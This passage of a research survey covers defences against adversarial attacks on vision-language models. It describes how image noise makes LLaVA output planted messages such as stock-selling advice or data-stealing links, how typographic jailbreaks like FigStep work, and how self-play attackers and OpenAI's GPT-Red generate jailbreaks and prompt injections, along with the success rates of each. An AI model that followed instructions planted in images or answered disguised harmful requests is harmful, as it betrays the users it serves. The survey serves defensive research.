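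When the request is in the text, the refusal $r$ depends only on it, while the correct answer $y$ also depends on what the picture shows.

Some attacks involve only the first goal. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a third party adds faint noise to a photograph of a train and puts it online. When an honest user asks LLaVA to describe the photograph, the model replies "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." Other target texts included a link to a website and a command to send an email. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the attack produced the exact target text in all 150 attempts, even when no colour value changed by more than 2/255. Refusal training does not help here, because the user's request is harmless.

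SafeMLLM and E2AT both aim to make the model refuse correctly, and they leave the vision encoder unchanged. Another line of work, which began earlier, retrains the encoder to help the model see images correctly.

### FARE: matching the original encoder

The oldest method in this line, TeCoA, trains CLIP to label attacked ImageNet photographs correctly. CLIP chooses a label by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of short texts such as "A photo of a dog". Schlarmann and colleagues identified two problems with this training. It uses only ImageNet's categories, so it can distort how the encoder represents everything else. It also compares only the directions of vectors, so their lengths can change freely, and a language model trained on the old lengths then receives unfamiliar input.

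Their own method, FARE, uses no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and trains a new encoder $\phi$ to produce the same output for an attacked picture as the original does for the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The inner problem uses ten steps of PGD to find the picture $z$ whose features are furthest from the original's.

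In the two-number example used for E2AT's projector, noise moved the features from $(1.0, 0.2)$ to $(1.0, 0.9)$, for a loss of 0.49. If training brings the features under attack back to $(1.0, 0.4)$, the loss falls to 0.04. An encoder that outputs $(0, 0)$ for every picture would have a loss of 1.04, because its output is compared with the frozen copy's $(1.0, 0.2)$. The frozen copy therefore rules out this trivial solution, which E2AT's projector formula permits.

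The same loss protects performance on clean pictures. Leaving the picture unchanged is one of the attacker's options, so

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2 \;\le\; L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x)$$

A small loss therefore means the new encoder also agrees with the old one on clean pictures. A developer can put the new encoder into an existing LLaVA without retraining anything else. Training takes two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

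A FARE encoder trained at 4/255 blocked all 150 attempts to make the model output a target text using image perturbations of up to 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the attack for 10,000 steps because they had found it much weaker with 500.

### Later ways to train the encoder

*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) passes the clean and attacked versions of a picture through the same encoder and maximises the cosine similarity of the two outputs. It treats each output in turn as a fixed target (stop-gradient), a common way to keep an encoder from giving every picture the same output. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the output vectors, so Sim-CLIP may share one of TeCoA's weaknesses.

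AdPO, by Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, also changes only the encoder, but judges it by the text that a language model writes from its output. To save computation, they train it with a small language model of 450 million parameters and then move the encoder to LLaVA-7B. The model describes a clean picture $x$, giving $y_w$, and an attacked version $x'$, giving $y_l$. The first loss is a form of DPO:

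$$L_{\text{PIO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, q)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x', q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x', q)}\right)$$

Adversary-Aware DPO, discussed earlier, uses this kind of loss to make refusals more probable than harmful answers. AdPO uses nearly the same mathematics to make good descriptions more probable than misled ones.

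This loss discourages the misled description but doesn't tell the model what to write about the attacked picture instead. A second loss therefore raises the probability of $y_w$ given $x'$. It weights each token by the probability $p_t$ that the model already gives it:

$$L_{\text{AIO}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the weight as a constant. A token with a probability of 0.9 counts ninety times as much as one with 0.01, so the encoder isn't pushed hard towards words that the attacked picture makes very unlikely. In an ablation that appears to use the question-answering benchmark VQAv2, AdPO scored 73.6 on clean pictures and 52.3 on attacked ones, compared with 70.0 and 41.1 when the second loss used ordinary weights.

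The table gives CIDEr scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions. CIDEr compares the model's caption with several that people wrote, and scores can exceed 100. All the retrained encoders were trained on noise of up to 2/255.

| Vision encoder | No attack | Noise of 2/255 | Noise of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 |
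| FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 111.2 | 54.5 | 31.8 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 |

AdPO captions clean images almost as well as CLIP does, and attacked images much better than FARE does. Its lead over FARE on 4/255 attacks shrinks if FARE also trains at 4/255, which raises FARE's score on those attacks to 40.9 but lowers its clean score to 102.4.

All these methods adjust the ordinary CLIP. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach, combining a frozen copy of the encoder, as in FARE, with a signal from captions.

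The alternative is to build robustness in from the start. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style encoder from scratch on web-scale data, pairing adversarially perturbed images with their captions. They then built a LLaVA model on this encoder and perturbed the images during instruction tuning too. They report that robustness improved over earlier methods by about 30% on captioning and 20% on visual question answering, and that the model hallucinated less.

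### Which robust encoders suit a language model

Malik and colleagues compared both approaches by building LLaVA-1.5-7B with different encoders. Training a multimodal model for every candidate is expensive, so they began with a cheaper test. They froze a robust encoder $\phi_r$ and trained a single matrix $W$ to map its output onto that of CLIP's encoder $\phi_c$, minimising

$$L_{\text{align}}(W) = 1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x),\, W\phi_r(x)\big)$$

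averaged over many pictures. (The algorithm in their appendix minimises squared distance instead.) They then used the mapped vectors to label pictures by comparing them with CLIP's text vectors, while an attacker added noise of up to 1/255. An encoder does well only if a simple linear map can turn its features into ones that match language, and if those features survive the noise.

The AdvXL encoders did best. They were trained first on attacked image-text pairs from the web, then on attacked ImageNet photographs. Encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did much worse.

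Malik and colleagues then put several encoders into LLaVA, including AdvXLCLIP, a version of AdvXL without the later ImageNet stage. They attacked 500 pictures from each of six benchmarks with noise of up to 8/255. The single attack takes 100 steps of an improved PGD against one reference answer. For the strongest attack, they used several reference answers, then attacked any picture the model still handled well again at higher numerical precision. In the table, captioning scores are averages over two benchmarks and question-answering scores are averages over four.

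| Vision encoder | Captions: no attack | Captions: single attack | Captions: strongest attack | Questions: no attack | Questions: strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
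| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as CLIP and FARE, and it beats FARE with and without an attack. Measured robustness also depends on which attack is used. FARE's caption score is 39.0 under the single attack but only 13.0 under the strongest one, so a test with the weaker attack would make FARE look three times as robust.

Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's limits to the requirement that its output stay close to the original CLIP's. That may be part of the reason, but AdvXLCLIP-L was also trained on far more attacked pictures, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. They also conclude that learning from image-text pairs matters more than scale alone, but this remains open because none of their encoders were trained on web-scale pictures without text. They do have evidence that the later ImageNet stage is harmful. AdvXL-H,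 which went through that stage, scores 82.9 on clean pictures and 32.9 under the strongest attack, while AdvXLCLIP-H, which didn't, averages 100.0 and 44.2.

Attacks on captions seem to work mainly through the encoder. Malik and colleagues optimised noise of 8/255 against a LLaVA with a CLIP encoder, then tested the noisy pictures on a LLaVA with a FARE encoder and the same kind of language model. The second model's COCO score fell only from 117.9 on clean pictures to 114.1. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA with noise made for OpenFlamingo, which has the same CLIP encoder but a different language model, and LLaVA's score fell from 115.5 to 25.5.

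A robust encoder also can't compensate for a weak one used alongside it. Under a single attack at 4/255, LLaVA scored 93.2 on COCO with AdvXL-G alone, but 18.1 with AdvXL-G and CLIP together.

An encoder trained to resist optimised noise can still handle other kinds of image degradation poorly. When Malik and colleagues increased fog from the mildest setting to the most severe, COCO scores fell by 14% with CLIP, 84% with FARE and 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L. Reduced contrast gave a similar pattern. With JPEG compression, CLIP had the largest drop, at 11%, compared with 8% for FARE and 3% for AdvXLCLIP-L.

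### Adversarial instruction tuning, and where it fails

The next experiment used adversarial images during LLaVA's instruction tuning, while the model learned to answer questions about them. The encoder stayed frozen, and training updated the projector and the language model with Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective, using a perturbation bound of 4/255 and three attack steps. The attacker can maximize the same loss that the defender minimizes here, because the correct answer stays the same under attack.

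| Encoder and training | Captions: no attack | Captions: strongest attack | Questions: no attack | Questions: strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ordinary tuning | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| CLIP, ordinary tuning | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, adversarial tuning | 54.8 | 0.8 | 36.5 | 0.3 |

With the robust encoder, adversarial tuning adds 1.9 points to captioning under attack and 4.3 to question answering, but lowers scores on clean pictures by a few points. The choice of encoder matters much more. The bigger AdvXLCLIP-H reaches 44.2 on captioning under attack with ordinary tuning.

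With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the same training nearly halves the clean caption score and gains almost nothing under attack. (Malik and colleagues report both attacked averages as zero, but their scores on the individual benchmarks average 0.8 and 0.3.) Testing with noise twice as large as in training doesn't explain the failure, because the caption score fell from 9.6 to 3.3 under the single attack at 4/255, the bound used in training. Malik and colleagues mention that this training also failed on a non-robust CLIP encoder in concurrent work.

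Malik and colleagues tried updating the encoder along with the rest of the model, but only with AdvXLCLIP-L. This lowered the caption score under the strongest attack from 43.5 to 35.1, and they conclude that instruction tuning should not update a robust encoder. The score may have dropped because a short training run with three-step attacks partly overwrites what the encoder learned in a much larger run. The result doesn't show whether updating an ordinary CLIP in this way would help or hurt.

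### Adding random noise at test time

The defender can instead add random noise $\eta$ to every incoming picture before the model processes it, which takes much less compute because it needs no training. In Malik and colleagues' tests with an ordinary CLIP encoder, this raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust encoders and hardly affected scores on clean pictures.

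The reason seems to be that optimised noise depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes, which random noise disrupts while leaving the ordinary content of a photograph recognisable. Malik and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the features of attacked pictures and those of the clean originals. With CLIP, it rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added random noise. Random noise had little to repair in their adversarially tuned model, where the similarity was already about 0.95 and hardly changed.

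An attacker who expects this defence can optimise for it, looking for a change that works on average over many samples of the random noise:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta+\eta_j,\, q)$$

Malik and colleagues also ran this attack, and the defence still helped substantially. But they caution that the result doesn't extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker, and recommend the method only where the attacker lacks full knowledge of the defence. Averaging over random noise makes the attacker's gradients less precise, so an attacker with more samples and steps might do better.

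They also measured the defence only on captions and questions. An attacker making a jailbreak picture can change pixels by far more than 8/255, and light random noise may not disrupt the attack. Another defence that needs no training is to warn the model in the prompt that the picture might be adversarial, but this made little difference with an ordinary encoder.

Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, are more optimistic about defences that alter the picture or its features at test time. On Food101, a set of food photographs, the best such method kept 63.8% accuracy under attack, while FARE kept only 11.7%. But the task was image classification, and the attack was ten steps of PGD at 1/255, far weaker than the attacks on LLaVA above.

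### What a better encoder does for refusals

Malik and colleagues' models had no training on refusals, and neither did the encoders from FARE or AdPO. Any effect on jailbreaks is therefore a side effect of seeing better. To interpret it, it helps to split the rate of harmful answers under attack, $h(\delta)$, into two parts:

$$h(\delta) = h(0) + \big[h(\delta) - h(0)\big]$$

The first part is the rate with an unmodified picture, and the second is the increase caused by the attack. An encoder that ignores the noise can remove the second part but has no obvious way to reduce the first.

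Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 40 harmful prompts using VAA, Qi and colleagues' image attack. With the original CLIP encoder, the model gave 12 harmful answers without an attack and 24 with noise of up to 16/255. With FARE, the hardened encoder, it gave 13 and 15. FARE removed nearly all of the attack's effect but left the model about as unsafe as it was to begin with. At 64/255, sixteen times the bound used in training, the model gave 23 harmful answers with FARE and 36 with CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

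AdPO is a partial exception. Liu and colleagues counted 8 harmful answers out of 40 with their encoder, both with and without an attack. With CLIP, they counted 14 without an attack and 25 with one. AdPO trains only on descriptions of pictures, so it isn't clear why it should reduce harmful answers to an unmodified picture. The difference without an attack is six prompts, and the undefended model's count was 12 in one study and 14 in the other, so chance may account for part of it.

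Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with the same kind of attack and about 1,200 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. They counted an answer as toxic if a classifier scored it above 0.5 for qualities such as insults, threats or obscenity.

| Noise bound | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXLCLIP-L | AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 238 | 217 | 196 |
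| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 422 | 272 | 252 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 454 | 271 | 261 |

The web-scale encoder roughly halves the number of toxic answers at every bound, and adversarial tuning lowers it slightly further. FARE does well at 16/255, but at 128/255 it is worse than no defence. Malik and colleagues give no counts for unmodified pictures, so we can't tell how much more a better encoder could help. The 196 toxic answers in the best case may all be ones that the model would have given for an unmodified picture. The classifier looks for offensive language, so it would probably miss polite instructions for making a weapon.

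Lu and colleagues found that encoder training also does little to stop jailbreaks delivered through text. A hardened encoder therefore only partly protects refusals, and it depends on a language model that already refuses most harmful requests.

### Why refusal training works with an ordinary encoder

The failure of adversarial tuning on CLIP seems to conflict with the success of SafeMLLM and E2AT, which also keep an ordinary CLIP encoder frozen.

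The likely explanation is that a refusal needs far less information from the picture than a caption does, though none of these papers tests this directly.

Suppose there are four equally likely pictures, and an attacker can make the encoder's output for any one of them look like the output for any other. The language model then can't distinguish the pictures. The best it can do is give each of the four captions a probability of 0.25, for a loss of $\log 4 = 1.39$, and more training won't lower that. But if the text asks how to build a bomb, the right response is to refuse whichever picture is shown, so the model can bring its loss close to zero by refusing based on the text alone.

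Training on captions in this situation also teaches the model to rely less on the picture, because the encoder's output has become unreliable. That would explain why clean captions got worse. With a robust encoder, the attacked features still identify the picture and the same training works, as Malik and colleagues found.

SafeMLLM supports this explanation best. Its harmful training examples contain free vectors instead of pictures, so the model must be learning to refuse regardless of what occupies the picture's position, rather than to see through noise. E2AT does train the projector to resist noise, but leaving out that stage made little difference.

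Differences in training data may also contribute. Malik and colleagues train only on attacked pictures, while SafeMLLM and E2AT also train on clean pictures with good answers. Clean examples might have prevented some of CLIP's fall in clean scores from 100.3 to 54.8. But the robust encoder lost only four points under the same objective, and the lack of clean examples wouldn't explain why CLIP's scores under attack didn't improve.

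The measures also differ. An attack success rate counts any harmless reply as a successful defence, even if it describes the image incorrectly, whereas a caption score requires an accurate description.

If this explanation is right, a LLaVA trained with SafeMLLM or E2AT should still describe attacked pictures about as badly as an undefended one, and should still repeat a planted message about the stock market. This would be easy to check. If it proved true, a developer who wanted protection from both kinds of attack would need a robust encoder as well as refusal training, which none of these experiments combined.

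The explanation also depends on the harmful request being in the text. In a typographic attack, the request is in the picture, so the model has to read the picture to know it should refuse. A better encoder could help the model recognise the request, but it could equally help the model carry it out.

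## Training against attacks that carry readable content

When an image contains a written request, the vision encoder represents the words correctly and the language model reads them, but the model then answers a request it would have refused as typed text. Training against small pixel changes doesn't address this failure. E2AT trains on changes of up to 8 levels, while black letters on a white page change some pixels by all 255. A robust encoder such as FARE's doesn't help either, because the attack needs no added noise and the encoder passes the request on intact.

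In the min-max objective, noise training covers only $S$, the set of small changes to each training picture, and no such change turns a photograph into a written request. Enlarging $S$ to include every picture with readable content would also include practically every other picture, and a gradient search would probably find effective noise long before it found a sentence. The defender therefore has to change $\mathcal{D}$, the training examples themselves.

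### Fixed safety fine-tuning

The simplest way to train against these attacks is to write the examples once. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, built VLGuard from 2,000 images, drawn from collections of hateful memes, bad advertisements, private photographs and similar material. GPT-4 with vision wrote the text. Each of the 977 harmful images has one instruction and an answer explaining what is wrong with the image. Each of the 1,023 harmless images has two instructions, one safe and one unsafe, so a model can't tell from the image alone whether to refuse. Fine-tuning LLaVA-7B on the resulting 3,000 or so pairs, together with 5,000 ordinary examples, took less than an hour on two A100s.

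FigStep's success rate fell from 90.4% to zero on LLaVA-7B and from 93.6% to 2% on MiniGPT-v2, although the training data included no FigStep images. These starting rates are much higher than the 40% that Yin and colleagues measured on LLaVA-7B, probably because Zong and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Both teams found almost no successes after training, so how they judged success matters little to the result.

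The training examples need to include images. Zong and colleagues trained another copy of LLaVA on text-only safety data. It refused every plain request from AdvBench but still answered 87% of FigStep's requests. It also answered 85% of unsafe instructions paired with a harmless image, compared with 0.9% after VLGuard training. R2D2, which also trains on text alone, was also vulnerable to FigStep.

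When training included the ordinary examples, the model answered 80.8% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Without those examples, it answered only 41.6%.

VLGuard protects much less well against optimised attacks, as Yin and colleagues' averages for LLaVA showed. Their separate results for the two models show that the weakness is greater in the smaller one (success rates in percent):

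| Attack | LLaVA-7B: undefended | LLaVA-7B: VLGuard | LLaVA-13B: undefended | LLaVA-13B: VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 40.0 | 2.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 21.6 | 0.0 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| ImgJP | 75.0 | 88.0 | 59.0 | 36.0 |
| VAA | 42.5 | 10.0 | 55.0 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 62.0 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 26.0 |
| AutoDAN | 89.0 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 61.0 |

E2AT has roughly the opposite profile on LLaVA-7B, with FigStep as its weak point, but SafeMLLM withstood nearly all attacks of both kinds.

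VAA is an exception among the optimised attacks: VLGuard stopped most of it, even though it uses image noise as ImgJP does. This is probably because ImgJP's search includes harmful requests, so its noise is optimised directly to exploit any weakness left by the fine-tuning. VAA's search leaves out such requests and so never tests the model's refusals. Zong and colleagues also used VAA in their white-box test, which may be why they found the fine-tuned models still safer than the originals under attack.

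### How far fixed examples reach

VLGuard training carries over to some harms it doesn't cover. When Zong and colleagues left out every privacy example and trained on 500 of the remaining images, the model still refused all the unsafe privacy images in the test.

Adversarial training transfers less easily to new kinds of image. *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmful text rendered in images transferred well to related attacks with embedded text, but only partly to another family of image attacks. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, add that font size and visual conditions vary in practice and that models differ widely in vulnerability. They conclude that no single defence will suit all models.

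Some attacks pair an image and a text that each look harmless. For example, a photograph of a locked door and the question "How do I get past this?" could together be a request for help with a burglary. *CrossGuard* (2025) uses automated red teaming to collect such pairs, and adds explicit attacks from VLGuard and FigStep. It trains LLaVA-1.5-7B on this mixture as a separate filter that decides whether a request should reach the main model. The main model is unchanged, so it has no extra protection against attacks that get past the filter.

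*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes only the vision encoder on safety data, adding random noise to about 70% of the training images to cover both kinds of image attack. The fine-tuning takes three hours on one A100. Random noise takes almost no compute to generate, but it is a much weaker attack than noise optimised against the model.

### Renewing the examples as the model changes

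Fixed training examples can become outdated because an attacker can reword whatever the model has learned to refuse. In *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the images from existing attacks and used a language model to improve the accompanying text over five rounds. The attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 38.6% to a peak of 78.6% against Qwen-VL-Plus, a commercial model that didn't change during the test.

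Their defence, CEMMA, alternates this search with retraining. The search rewrites successful prompts, combines the structure of one prompt with the request of another, and compares successes with failures to see what made the difference. One generation then goes as follows:

1. Run a population of 20 attacks, each consisting of an image, a text prompt and a label for the harmful aim, against the current model.
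2. Have a judge score each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), or −1 if it is off topic. The judge sees the answer and the aim, but not the image or the prompt.
3. Add every attack that drew a relevant and harmful answer to an archive, which keeps the successes from earlier generations.
4. Rewrite each harmful answer as a refusal and pair it with the attack that produced it.
5. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on the archive and on harmless conversations from VLGuard.

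The relevance check matters because a search rewarded only for harmful answers could drift to a different, easier request. In symbols, with $\mathcal{A}_k$ for the archive and $\theta_k$ for the current model's weights, each generation computes

$$\mathcal{A}_{k+1} = \mathcal{A}_k \cup \{(x,q) \text{ that succeed against } \theta_k\}$$

CEMMA's outer problem is much the same as E2AT's, with one loss for refusing attacks and one for answering harmless questions. The inner problem is different because PGD searches for the worst small change to a given picture, while CEMMA searches for whole new examples and is not guaranteed to find the worst ones.

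Shi and colleagues describe a training mixture of 5% archived attacks and 90% harmless conversations, which leaves 5% unaccounted for. The archive is also small. Their main experiment ran for three generations of 20 attacks, so under the published algorithm the archive can't have held more than 60.

The table compares the success rates, in percent, of the original, unevolved attacks against models trained with CEMMA and with fixed fine-tuning. The first three attacks belong to families that both methods trained on. Mirror and WR are variants of one attack that disguises the request in the image. The related images are of the kind used in MM-SafetyBench.

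| Test attack | Qwen3-VL-8B: undefended | Fixed | CEMMA | LLaVA-1.5-7B: undefended | Fixed | CEMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Related images | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| FigStep | 30.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WR (unseen) | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Related images (unseen) | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
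| VLGuard requests (unseen) | 17.9 | 13.2 | 5.1 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 34.2 |

Fixed fine-tuning accounts for most of the reduction in successful attacks. It already reaches zero in seven of the twelve comparisons, and CEMMA improves on it in the other five, but those improvements rest on few cases. Shi and colleagues don't give the size of their test sets, but the percentages fit about 39 VLGuard requests per model. On LLaVA, the drop from 39.5% to 34.2% would then be from 15 successes to 13. Over all the unseen attacks on Qwen3-VL, the reported rates of 7.69% and 2.53% fit 6 successes out of 78 and 2 out of 79. CEMMA's advantage doesn't seem to come from refusing everything, because it refused none of the harmless test prompts.

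The last row also shows that training on the right material helps. LLaVA trained directly on VLGuard's harmful examples answered fewer than 1% of unsafe requests from the same collection, while a model trained with CEMMA, which used only VLGuard's harmless conversations, still answered about a third. The two experiments used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Here, a few thousand varied examples seem to protect the model better than a few dozen evolved ones.

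CEMMA never changes an image, because Shi and colleagues reasoned that changing both inputs would enlarge the search and could alter what the request means. They acknowledge that this leaves attacks through the image unexplored. Training therefore covers new wording, but not new fonts, layouts, drawings or optimised noise. The researchers also tested the trained models on fixed sets of attacks, without rerunning the search to see whether it could still find successful ones.

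### Attackers that learn, in text models

CEMMA's attacker is a fixed language model that searches for attacks. In text-only work, the attacker now often learns through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a request to get past its own defences, then answers the rewritten request, and a separate model judges the answer. Some of the requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of these, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

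Let $r(a,d)$ be the judge's score for answer $d$ to prompt $a$, negative if the answer is harmful and zero if it is a bare refusal. The idealised game is

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(a,d)\big]$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the strategies of attacker and defender. Self-RedTeam's authors prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The reasoning is short. Suppose some prompt drew an answer with a negative score. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's average score at equilibrium would have to be negative too. But the defender could get zero by refusing everything, so it can't have been playing its best strategy.

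The theorem assumes that the judge is right and that training reaches an equilibrium, which nobody has shown it does. It also covers only prompts that the attacker can send, so if the attacker writes only text, the theorem guarantees nothing about images, even in theory.

Self-play gave better results than training on fixed attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark succeeded 74.2% of the time against the original model, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. Role-play jailbreaks known as DAN succeeded about 10% of the time after either kind of training. New attacks still succeeded after self-play, including X-Teaming, in which a team of language models plans an attack over several conversation turns. Its success rate was 66%, down from 76%.

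Self-play also kept the attacks varied, because a defender that learns to block a common tactic forces the attacker to find another. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) objects to using one model for both roles. Sharing weights can mix up the two objectives, and the attacker may even refuse to write attacks. The alternative it proposes, AdvGame, trains two separate models. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also use two, and train them with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO has a model try the same task several times and compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

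$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose an attacker makes eight attempts, and two succeed with reward 1 while six fail with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has a normalized score of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the successful prompts more probable. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The attacker and defender therefore both learn little when the attacker is weak, so Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker alone before alternating between the two.

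They compared the resulting defenders with those from earlier methods, whose figures they took from the AdvGame paper. Every defender started as Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 |
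| GRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 |

The methods with separate models did better, which fits the objection to shared weights, although they also differ in other ways. A larger attacker also seems to produce a safer defender. GRPO's main weakness was that its attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this is why the defender did poorly on DAN. Two published remedies were meant to keep the attacker's wording varied, but its underlying strategy stayed much the same.

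### Attackers that learn, with images

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), another text-only self-play method, calls the extension to images essential future work. Dai, Liu and colleagues had already built one version in *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025), which uses GRPO to train two multimodal models, an attacker and a defender, in alternation. The attacker takes an existing image, often a harmless one, and writes a new harmful question about it or strengthens an old one. It earns a reward when a separate safety model judges the defender's answer unsafe.

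Dai and colleagues then give the defender each new pair of image and question several times and keep the pair only if at least half the answers are unsafe. The defender trains on these pairs and an equal number of ordinary examples. Its reward is 1 if it refuses when it should or answers when it should, and 0 otherwise. The method detects refusals by checking for phrases from a fixed list. Labelling therefore takes little work, since nobody has to write example answers, but the defender is also rewarded for any reply to a harmful request that contains a refusal phrase, even if harmful content follows. Dai and colleagues report that the method substantially reduced attack success on four benchmarks, including FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, while preserving general performance.

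SecTOW shares CEMMA's limitation that the attacker writes text but does not alter the images. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trains an attacker that alters images and adapts to the defender, but it aims to stop the model from misperceiving images and treats jailbreak resistance as a separate problem. None of this academic work trains an attacker to design images that get harmful requests answered.

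### What OpenAI reports about its deployed models

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker model that designs pictures, though mainly for *prompt injections* rather than jailbreaks. Prompt injections are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The attacker started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of defenders, using about as much computation as OpenAI's reinforcement-learning runs for its recent GPT-5 models. It can try an attack on the defender and revise it based on the response.

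For image attacks, the attacker can use an image generator and must submit a finished picture. In one type of exercise, the defender operates a computer from screenshots, and the attacker controls a small area of a web page, such as a banner advertisement. In another, the attacker adds a picture to the defender's search results or documents, or replaces an existing one. A replacement has to preserve the facts needed for the original task, so the defender can't ignore it. In one example, the attacker produced a realistic coffee shop receipt that included a web address for stealing data. The defender earns its reward by ignoring the planted instruction and finishing the task.

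OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red's exercises, and has trained each production model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. In scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. For several kinds of attack kept out of training, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

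At least one major developer reports adversarial training on attacks carried by images, but none of its published results separate images from text, so readers can't tell how well the training works on images. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on jailbreaks than on other attacks, and the jailbreak exercises they describe are text conversations.

Resistance to injections may not carry over to typographic jailbreaks. A model can learn to resist injections by ignoring instructions written in a picture and following only the user's. In a FigStep attack, however, the user is the attacker and asks the model to act on the picture's contents. A model that has learned only to follow the user's instructions over the picture's would not have learned to refuse such a request.

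## What robustness costs in ordinary usefulness

Adversarial training takes computation and can make a model worse at ordinary tasks, such as reading a chart. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*. A model that misreads a sign needs better visual features, but if it refuses to read the sign, it probably needs more harmless examples in training. An average score for answer quality doesn't distinguish between these two problems.

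### Why robustness and accuracy can conflict

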